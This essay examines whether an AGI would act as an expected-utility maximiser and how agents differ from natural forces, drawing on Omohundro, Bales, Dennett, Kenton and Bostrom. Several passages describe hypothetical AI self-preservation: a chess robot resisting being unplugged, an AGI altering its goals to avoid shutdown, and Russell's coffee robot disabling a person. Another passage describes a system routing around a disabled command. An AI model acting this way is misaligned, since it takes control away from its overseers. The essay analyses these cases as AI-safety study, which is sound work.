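# Whether an AGI would be an agent maximising a utility function, and how that differs from a natural force

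## The claim that an AGI would maximise a utility function

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least roughly as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Since about 2007, a number of writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have argued that an AGI would act as though it had assigned a number to every outcome it could bring about. They argue that it would always take the action whose possible outcomes had the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists call this maximising expected utility, and they developed the idea to describe an ideally rational person.

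Nobody can observe an AGI before one is built, so a general rule about how capable systems choose would be useful in advance. Some well-known warnings about AI also start from the claim that an AGI would maximise a utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, the AI developer Steve Omohundro (2009) used it to predict that even a chess-playing robot would try to stop people unplugging it, since it can't play chess while it is off. If the claim is false, these warnings need some other support.

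### Three ways to predict a powerful system

Someone could try to predict a chess computer's next move in three ways. They could treat it as a mechanism, record the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to work out the next state, though this would be hopeless in practice. They could treat it as something like a person and expect it to tire in a long game or go easy on a child. Or they could treat it as a reasoner with a goal, consider only that goal and the moves available, and expect a move that helps it win. Under this last approach, they would not expect the computer to tire or show mercy unless they had separate evidence that it would.

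When we treat something as a reasoner, we can be confident of the outcome without knowing what steps it will take. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves, but he could predict the result because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve and trusted him to be good at it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn, but she can still be fairly sure of getting there.

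A common objection to attributing goals to software is that the goal belongs to the human operator and the program has none. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) accepts this objection for calculators and compilers, but thinks it has become less convincing for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. When one of these systems books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine calls this habit the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

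An AGI's goals need not be ones that a person would have. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes dangerous AI as a new kind of entity that pursues its own ends and is mostly indifferent to people, not as a machine that hates people or one that merely misunderstands its instructions. Expected utility theory gives this picture a mathematical form.

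### Beliefs, utilities and a worked example

An agent is a system that selects actions for their expected effects and would act differently if those effects were different. The second condition matters more, and Levine tests it by imagining a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further, and the thermostat keeps it running. A person who found that the dial worked backwards would turn it the other way. Levine places the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agency, below a chess engine and then a human being, rather than denying it any agency at all. The definition is also best read as a matter of degree, since a system can meet it across a wide range of changed circumstances or across hardly any.

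To predict what an agent will do, one needs to know both what it believes and what it favours. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone, which could deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a perfectly friendly goal, the drone is unsafe if its map marks a motorway as the customer's address. Expected utility theory describes an agent's beliefs with credences, which are the probabilities it gives to states of the world. It describes what the agent favours with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent favours it.

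The way to combine them is familiar from gambling. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the case of a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or £3. Money is not all that an agent may care about, so the theory puts utilities in place of pounds, and the true chances are often unknown, so it puts credences in place of chances. The expected utility of an act a is then

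EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

where the sum runs over every possible state of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in that state, and U is its utility function. In words: take each way the world might be, ask how good the result of the act would be in it, multiply by how likely the agent thinks it is, and add everything up. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the act with the highest total.

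An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella might assign a value of 10 to staying dry without one, 8 to staying dry with one (umbrellas are a nuisance), and 0 to getting wet. Its choice then depends on how likely it thinks rain is.

| Credence in rain | Leave the umbrella | Take the umbrella | Predicted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 8 | Take it |
| 20% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 8 | Either |
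| 10% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 8 | Leave it |

The agent wants the same things in every row, but a change in the weather forecast is enough to reverse what it does. A change of goal can also reverse it. If carrying an umbrella bothered the agent less, so that staying dry with one was worth 9.5, it would take the umbrella even at a 10% chance of rain. So an onlooker who sees only that the agent left its umbrella at home cannot tell whether it expected sunshine or strongly dislikes carrying an umbrella.

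The scale and zero point of the numbers are arbitrary. Doubling them all changes the scores in the top row to 14 and 16, but the same act still scores highest. Adding a constant to every outcome makes no difference either. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, stresses that utility is therefore not an extra substance that an agent collects on top of the things it already wanted. Utility is also not pleasure, and it is unrelated to utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that everyone's welfare counts equally. A utility function can rank wet above dry, or paperclips above people.

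### Explicit and as-if maximisers

Saying that an AGI maximises expected utility could mean either of two things. An explicit maximiser stores probabilities and utilities and calculates with them. An as-if maximiser makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser, whatever happens inside it.

Yudkowsky explains the weaker reading with Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000. The experimenters asked people to imagine Robert deciding whether to spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs, and most subjects were angry that he would even consider the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million, a long list of options and the sole aim of saving as many lives as he can. Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He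 could have bought the machine, saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. Robert avoids every mistake of this kind only if his choices fit some constant price per life (leaving aside options too big for what remains of the budget).

None of this means that Robert has a price in mind. He might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse everything above $600,000, with nothing on the list in between. A price of $510,000 would then describe his choices as well as $590,000 does. He may even find pricing a life repugnant, and just reshuffle the budget until he can see no way to save anyone else. An observer can still use the price to predict what Robert will do with next year's list.

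Predicting an AGI's choices requires only the as-if reading, because if two systems make the same choices in every situation, a forecast that is right about one is right about the other. This holds even if one multiplies probabilities by utilities and the other does something nobody understands. Bales therefore uses the as-if version and takes no position on how an AGI would work internally.

But the explicit reading has consequences of its own, and Omohundro adopted it. He thought that a machine able to rewrite its own software would need to know exactly what the rewriting was for. A goal buried in a complicated algorithm could change by accident, and a machine that loved books might end up burning them. So the machine would write out its utility function and guard it. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, if the written-out function took up a lot of memory, the machine might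 delete the parts it did not expect to use, which only an explicit maximiser could do. Likewise, an engineer who hopes to open up a system and edit its goals wants to know whether it contains a utility function, and evidence about its choices alone will not settle that.

### How the claim developed

The mathematics is much older than its application to AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s, and later economists and statisticians extended it to cases where nobody knows the objective probabilities. They started from axioms, which are conditions they thought any rational person's preferences should meet.

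In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) asked why an AI system that came about in some complicated way would obey a list of axioms. He therefore based the argument on wasted resources instead. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and energy, and he called anything that uses these with no benefit by the system's own standards a vulnerability. His usual example is a traveller with circular preferences. In Yudkowsky's later version, which adds prices, someone in Berkeley pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, which he prefers, then $50 to get to San Jose, which he likes better still, then $50 to return to Berkeley, which he likes better than San Jose. He ends up where he started, $150 poorer. Omohundro relied on a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

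Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine could find and remove weaknesses before anyone exploited them, whereas evolution removes only those that have actually harmed an animal's ancestors. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Its ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He concluded that the economists' rational agent, a poor model of human beings, would be a much better model of AI. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper that accompanied the talk, described self-improving systems as converging on a single architecture drawn from von Neumann's economics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), his best-known paper, derived from the same premises a set of tendencies that advanced AI systems would show unless their designers counteracted them.

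All of this depends heavily on the machine's ability to inspect and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky's 2015 article on the explainer site Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, assumes only some strong and general pressure towards competence. Programmers, for example, do not want their system to waste money on circular taxi rides, and a training process that rewards results will tend to penalise the habit even if nobody involved knows the theorems. Yudkowsky also weakened the conclusion. Because perfect consistency takes more computation than any real system has, he claimed only that people would be unable to point in advance to a large, damaging inconsistency in a highly optimised agent. He reasoned that a flaw simple enough for people to predict would be simple enough for the agent to remove. He thought it very likely that some possible designs escape the argument, and he advised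 against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the argument turned out to be wrong. His 2019 essay, written in 2017, presents the same reasoning for newcomers.

The idea is still in use. In September 2026, Levine wrote that one reason to model AI systems as utility maximisers is that exploitable agents are selected against.

### Bales's three premises

By the time Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, took the argument up, it existed mainly in talks and online essays, and its parts were not always easy to separate. In order to test it he reduced it to three premises:

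1. Exploitability: if an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades, each of which it will accept, that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: an AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that an AGI will behave as if maximising expected utility helps people to make practically useful predictions about what it will do.

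Philosophers call the series of trades in the first premise a money pump, and the taxi circuit is a simple one. Bales uses four axioms, so the premise needs a money pump for violations of each one. The argument for Avoidance is that developers will work hard to make AGI competent. They will keep the systems that perform well, drop those that do not, and probably use AI to help with both building and selecting systems. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should tend to remove that weakness.

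The first two premises together imply that an AGI will satisfy every axiom. A representation theorem is a proof that any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it had credences and a utility function and always took the act with the highest expected utility. The AGI will therefore be an as-if maximiser of expected utility.

Bales acknowledges that this derivation does not involve informativeness. He adds it because an abstract model of AGI would have little point if people could not use it to predict what an AGI would do. Forecasting was easy in the umbrella example because the utilities were given as 10, 8 and 0. Informativeness concerns how much a forecaster could predict knowing only that some such utilities exist.

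## How a reasoning agent differs from a natural force

Anyone who calls an AGI an agent is predicting, even without knowing its utilities, that it will look for another route to its goal if people block the first. The American psychologist William James used this behaviour to tell minds from mere matter in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card for ever instead of going round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet while nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her.

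James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise towards the air, but if an upturned jar of water is in the way, they lodge under its base. A frog under the jar also hits the glass, but it explores until it finds its way down under the rim and out. James wrote that Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely, whereas the filings have a fixed path, and whether it gets them to the magnet depends on accidents. He took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind.

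Some natural processes look more like Romeo than the filings do. Water will flow round a wall if the way round leads downhill. But it won't climb a low ridge to reach a deep valley on the far side, as a person would. The frog shows this difference better than Romeo does, because it has to swim down before it can go up.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used two devils to describe the difference between facing a determined opponent and facing nature. The Manichaean devil is determined to win, so he bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it if he sees that someone is beginning to work it out. The Augustinian devil is only our own ignorance. Discovering how nature works may take all our effort, but nature does not then change to confuse us.

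This difference affects how people should work. Wiener thought a physicist's success depends on her best moments, because she can take her time over an experiment, while a chess player's depends more on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. He added that he did effective work in science himself, but carelessness kept ruining his chess.

### Defending two gates

Suppose a town has two gates, A and B, and can reinforce only one. A reinforced gate always holds, but if the water strikes the other gate, the town loses 100. In a flood, the water strikes gate A with probability 0.9 and gate B with probability 0.1. Reinforcing A gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, while reinforcing B gives 90. The town should therefore reinforce A, and it has no reason to hide the work.

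Now suppose the threat is an enemy commander who struck gate A in nine of his last ten raids, the same record as the flood's. When the town reinforces A, he sees the masons at work and attacks B, and the loss is 100. His record was accurate, but it described what he did when A was weak.

If the commander has to choose without seeing the work, the town can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that it reinforces A. The expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) from an attack on A and 100 × p from an attack on B. A commander who has guessed p will attack where the expected loss is larger. The town minimises that larger loss by setting p to one half, which makes both losses 50.

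| Town's policy | Flood | Commander who sees the work | Commander who knows only the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce A | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforce B | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If a town treats the commander like a flood, it loses 100 when it could have limited the loss to 50. Treating the flood like a commander is also a mistake, because tossing a coin raises the town's expected loss from 10 to 50. Wiener warned scientists against this second mistake, which he called "shadow-boxing with ghosts".

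In a real flood, strengthening gate A could make the water it holds back rise at B, and engineers can allow for that when they estimate the probabilities. But the water goes to B because of the pressure on it at that moment, whereas the commander goes there because of what he expects to happen when he arrives.

### The objection that nature also optimises

Physicists also describe lifeless nature as though it had a goal. A ball released on the side of a valley settles at the bottom, as if it were minimising its height. A ray of light passing from air into water bends so that its travel time is stationary, meaning that a slightly different route would take almost exactly as long. This is often the quickest route. *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, notes that much of modern computational science rests on the tendency of physical and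 biological systems to follow optimisation principles. An AGI that maximises utility may therefore differ from a ray of light only in which quantity it optimises.

Light does not choose its path by looking ahead, as a reasoning agent can. The principle of least time applies to a ray between two fixed points, and the person doing the calculation chooses both. A lamp sends out light in all directions, and the principle gives the path of the ray that reaches a given spot under the water. If someone slides a sheet of glass into the way, a different ray will reach that spot, but no ray will leave the lamp at a new angle because of the glass. By contrast, a lifeguard running towards a swimmer would set off in a different direction if she knew there was deep mud further along.

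The ball is a harder case, because it ends up at the bottom from many different starting points. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, notes that most proposed definitions of optimisation include any system that settles into a stable state. It calls such cases boring and says people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. So a useful definition has to separate the ball from the lifeguard, or at least explain how much they differ.

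### Which description predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for the difference in how people predict things. Someone who predicts a chess computer's moves from its circuits is taking what he called the physical stance, and someone who predicts them from its goal is taking the intentional stance. Between them he put the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, as when we trust an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing its circuits. The best stance for a given system is the one that gives good predictions for the least effort.

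*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do so directly. Similarly, we don't need to give light a goal to explain how a ray bends at a surface, because the law of refraction already predicts it. By contrast, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. So it can be useful to describe a system as having goals, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, even if the system only reacts to the current position.

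Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. They define a device by a rule that takes what the system has sensed and done and gives its next action. They define an agent by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best available step towards that goal. An observer starts by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

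P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

In a test of this method, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it could make some mistakes. In the device descriptions, its last move and what was in front of it determined its next move. On one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent descriptions gave this path a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and the device descriptions gave it about 1 in 77 million, so the triangle was roughly 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell below one in a hundred million. A triangle that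 turned whenever it met a wall also came out as a device, because a simple rule explained its path better, though an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

Other runs were less obvious. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but it still counted as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device would hardly have got there by luck. On another run, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. The triangle was almost certainly an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but the device descriptions fitted the same path better if the observer assumed a single constant goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and treat agency as relative to the observer's background knowledge and biases.

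### Disturbing the system

A definition can also rely on how a system responds to interference, without referring to an observer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2020 proposal of this kind by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint. Under this proposal, a complete physical system, such as a valley with a ball in it, is an optimising system if it reaches a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and still reaches one of the targets when disturbed on the way.

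The ball in the valley passes, but billiard balls rolling around a table do not, since a nudge to one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because if someone pushes it into a new orbit, it stays there.

Flint grants that the ball optimises, and he treats its difference from an intelligent system as one of degree. If someone builds a fence across the slope, the ball on its own will stop there, like James's filings at the card, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. A system that includes the robot can recover from many more kinds of disturbance. It is also easy to retarget. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, while no change that small would make the ball roll up there by itself.

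Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition of an optimising system does not specify which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment. The definition is also very broad. It would include an epidemic that spreads from a few cases to most of a population despite local setbacks, yet a health service would plan differently for an epidemic than for saboteurs.

They also criticise the comparison of agents and devices for considering only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

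Kenton and colleagues base their own definition of an agent on this contrast. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

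An experimenter can change the world and see what the mouse does. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants it should start choosing left. If the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, the mouse should also choose left, because that now makes it more likely to end up on the right. The mouse needs some way to learn about these changes, such as repeated trials. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

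Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system. One assumption is that agents always maximise expected utility, so the theorem is not evidence that they do. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also report some that are not there.

### Applying the tests

Applying these tests to a thermostat, a tree, a hurricane and natural selection shows how far the tests agree. The thermostat entries follow examples that Dennett, Orseau and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues discuss, and the tree is one of Flint's examples of an optimising system. The other entries are attempts to apply the same definitions to new cases.

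| System | Most useful stance | Optimising system? | Agent or device description? | Adapts if its actions have other effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Design or intentional | Yes, with its heater and room | About equally good | Not alone, but yes with its designers |
| Tree | Design | Yes | Probably device | Largely not alone, but yes with its evolution |
| Hurricane | Physical | Weakly, while it is over warm water | Device | No |
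| Natural selection | Design, for the organisms it produces | Yes, in a stable environment | Unclear | Yes, over generations |

A thermostat is on the border between a device and an agent, because the rule "turn on the heat below 20 degrees" describes it about as simply as the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees". The causal test gives a clearer answer. A thermostat alone fails the test, because it does not adapt if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The learned policy is fixed after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

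More recent work also tends not to count thermostats as agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes them because they only compare the temperature with a setting and never weigh up their situation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and warns against judging by behaviour alone, since outside constraints can stop a capable system from acting as it otherwise would.

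A tree keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch, and many trees can sprout again even from a stump. No machine can recover from damage like that. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that a living thing's most basic goal, to stay alive, comes from its own organisation, while a machine's goal comes from its designer. But the paper's account of agency in the strong sense also requires a system to adjust how it interacts with the world in light of what has not happened yet, and that is hard to find in a tree. A tree that leans towards a lamp would probably go on leaning even if the light were too weak to feed it, though natural selection might remove the habit over many generations.

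A hurricane can keep its shape through some disturbances while it has warm water beneath it, so it may be a weak optimising system. But it has no preferred destination, and if something pushes it off course, it simply follows the new one. Considering the thermostat's origins helped, but doing the same for a hurricane does not, because no designer or selection process shaped its path to lead anywhere in particular. A hurricane also doesn't adjust its behaviour to get around a sea wall that people are building.

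The tests give the most mixed results for natural selection. Wiener described it as producing the appearance of purpose, because organisms vary in many directions, the badly adapted ones die out, and the rest look designed. But it passes a version of the causal test, because if the environment changes so that different traits lead to more offspring, the population will change too. Wiener noticed this in medicine, where a germ that doctors seem to have beaten may mutate as if it intended to send them back to the start.

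A germ is still different from the commander. Germs keep dying at gate A until a mutant happens to get through gate B, whereas the commander goes to B on the first day. He can also accept a loss now for a gain later, for example by retreating to draw out the garrison. Natural selection rarely does this, because it works on effects that have already occurred, not on estimates of what will happen next.

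*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) limits the word "agency" to systems that, like a commander, model the world, compare the consequences of their available actions, and pick the one that best advances their goals. The warning that an AGI will get round a new defence at the first attempt depends on the AGI having this kind of agency. If an AGI were only like a germ, the warning would be much weaker, since people would have time to watch it fail.

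An AI system does not need retraining to behave like the commander, because it can take in new information as it works even if its policy is fixed. For example, a system that reads in an error message that someone has disabled a command might try a different one. Whether we describe this as changing its policy or following a single complicated one, the system has found another way to its goal.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

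These disagreements might mean that agency is not a single property, and so not a natural kind, which is a category that exists whether or not people find it useful. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, since all gold atoms have the same number of protons. Agency might be more like the category of weeds. Gardeners use the word without much trouble, even though weeds have nothing in common except that they grow where people don't want them.

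James thought that the boundary of the mental was vague. He described experiments in which a headless frog used its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If the researcher amputated that foot, the frog would often use its left foot instead. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord has a purpose of its own, because a mere machine would not switch feet, just as pulling one trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun does not fire the other barrel. James reported their reasoning without deciding whether they were right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching what a system does or by looking for goals inside it. Researchers have nonetheless started trying to measure it in language models.

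The case for treating agency as a matter of degree is strong. Flint's robots and balls lie on one scale, and Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives a probability. The town can still test for the difference between the commander and the flood by finding out whether reinforcing gate A makes an attack on gate B more likely. People have to decide where the system begins and ends, what to change, and whether the system can learn of the change, but the result is then a fact about the system. Listing the obstacles that a system can get round is usually more informative than saying whether it is an agent.

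None of these tests shows that every real agent is an imperfect version of one ideal, the utility maximiser, though treating agency as a natural kind can also make it seem so. A mouse that follows the cheese from one side to the other shows that it prefers cheese to no cheese. It would still pass the causal test if it had no settled preference between cheese and a warm nest, or if it chose between them differently from one day to the next.

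## Assuming reasoning without assuming human motives

When an opponent attacks a chess program's queen, the program will usually move or defend it. The program doesn't need fear to do this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, the AI researcher Yann LeCun describes how such programs choose moves. One component suggests promising moves, another rates the positions they lead to, and the program explores only the best ones further. Lines of play that lose the queen for nothing usually get low ratings. A spectator might still say that the program is afraid of losing its queen, and this would predict its next move fairly well.

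When a chess program can win by giving up its queen, our prediction depends on whether we assume it fears losing the queen or calculates its chance of winning. Suppose it rates that chance at 60% if the queen retreats and 99% if it lets the opponent take the queen, because checkmate follows. It will give up the queen, whereas a player afraid of losing the queen might not even consider the move.

Assuming that an AGI would work out which actions serve its goals does not require assuming that it would have human motives such as ambition, fear, spite or kindness. People often confuse these assumptions, perhaps because every skilled reasoner they have met was human. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them. Expecting a chess program to find good moves is not anthropomorphic, because its past games are evidence that it can. Expecting an AGI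 to feel either gratitude or resentment towards the people who built it is anthropomorphic.

### Where human motives come from

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky used the covers of old science fiction magazines to illustrate a mistake about motives. The covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the women attractive and apparently assumed, without asking why, that a giant insect would too.

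In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this passage and adds that an AI could be even less like us than the alien. Because the alien evolved, it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and if it came from a social species it might resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom thinks we overlook this because we compare people only with one another. For example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

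Yudkowsky's post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* gives a genetic reason for this similarity. When many genes depend on one gene, a mutation in it tends to break everything that relies on it, so evolution conserves it and all humans share one brain architecture. No similar constraint keeps AI designs alike. Yudkowsky thought two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia do, and he compared the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) made the idea of a space of minds more definite by treating it as the set of all programs that show intelligence, which includes any accurate simulation of a human brain.

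Yampolskiy and Fox argue in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that human goals and moral feelings depend on the environments in which our species developed, and that most possible minds would have nothing like them. An AGI's mind would resemble ours only if its makers specifically modelled it on the human mind.

This argument removes a reason for expecting human motives, but it does not show that strange ones are likely. Most possible arrangements of a lorryload of bricks are not houses, but builders regularly make houses because they do not arrange bricks at random. Developers do not pick programs at random either. Bostrom separately argued that we should expect strange goals because an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach would be easier to build than one with human values. That was plausible when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand,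 but it is less convincing for systems whose training begins with a huge amount of human writing.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's central claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents at almost any point on the graph. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might have too little memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

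The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. It would realise, for example, that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and it would stop. Bostrom could answer with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument does not depend on it. An agent might be motivated by a moral truth and still want paperclips more. It might also be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty reveals moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly to get what he wants.

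Bostrom's reply depends partly on his narrow definition of intelligence, but an AGI has to match people across most cognitive tasks, including thinking about right and wrong. Yampolskiy and Fox point out, however, that a machine that correctly predicted people's answers to moral questions would only have shown that it could predict them. A successful con man may understand his victims' consciences very well. To refute the thesis, an objector needs to show that understanding a moral reason always produces a motive strong enough to override any competing motives, which is much more controversial than the claim that moral truths exist.

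Yampolskiy and Fox also doubt that an agent would argue itself into new goals, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. They quote the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he did not want people to be killed. For the same reason, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would refuse a change that made it kind.

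An agent that would otherwise keep its goal may have reason to change it when others can see what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip-maximising AGI whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. Suppose that if it keeps its present goal, it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips, or 100 on average. If it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, they will leave it on and it will make 400. By its original standard, it should change its goal. Promising to respect their wishes would not be enough, because the programmers know it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat to it.

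A less intelligent machine might not have thought of this, so intelligence can affect which goals an agent ends up with. Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They keep a weak version, which says that almost every such combination is possible in some environment, such as one where the AGI is too powerful to care what others think. They add that none of this makes AGI less risky.

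The idea of a "level" of intelligence is open to question. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that no single number can capture it. On this view, Bostrom's graph would need many axes for ability, not one. A looser form of the thesis still holds, because a system could use an uneven set of abilities for very different ends. But developers produce a system's abilities by training it on particular tasks, so in practice its abilities and goals may come from the same training.

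### Whether the fear of AI is a projection

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI takeover attribute "a parochial alpha-male psychology" to intelligence. He argued that despots are a product of natural selection in one species of primate, while intelligence is only the ability to find new means to a goal. He found it telling that few forecasters expect AI to develop along what he called female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

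LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies. The males fight because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. But the males benefit from winning, and an agent could notice such an advantage by reasoning, without any hormones.

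Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so he and Bostrom agree about more than they seem to. They differ over whether an agent that doesn't value power for its own sake might still seek it as a means to another goal.

When LeCun posted the article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Even without hatred or ambition, the robot would press the button, because doing so raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%.

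Russell's example shows that human motives are unnecessary, but it relies on the robot's goal as well as its reasoning. If the robot treated harm to a person as a hundred times worse than a missing coffee, it would not press the button, because it would gain the equivalent of a hundredth of a coffee and lose the equivalent of a hundred. LeCun replied that designers would obviously include such safeguards, just as carmakers fit brakes. He also noted that the robot would no longer have a reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate.

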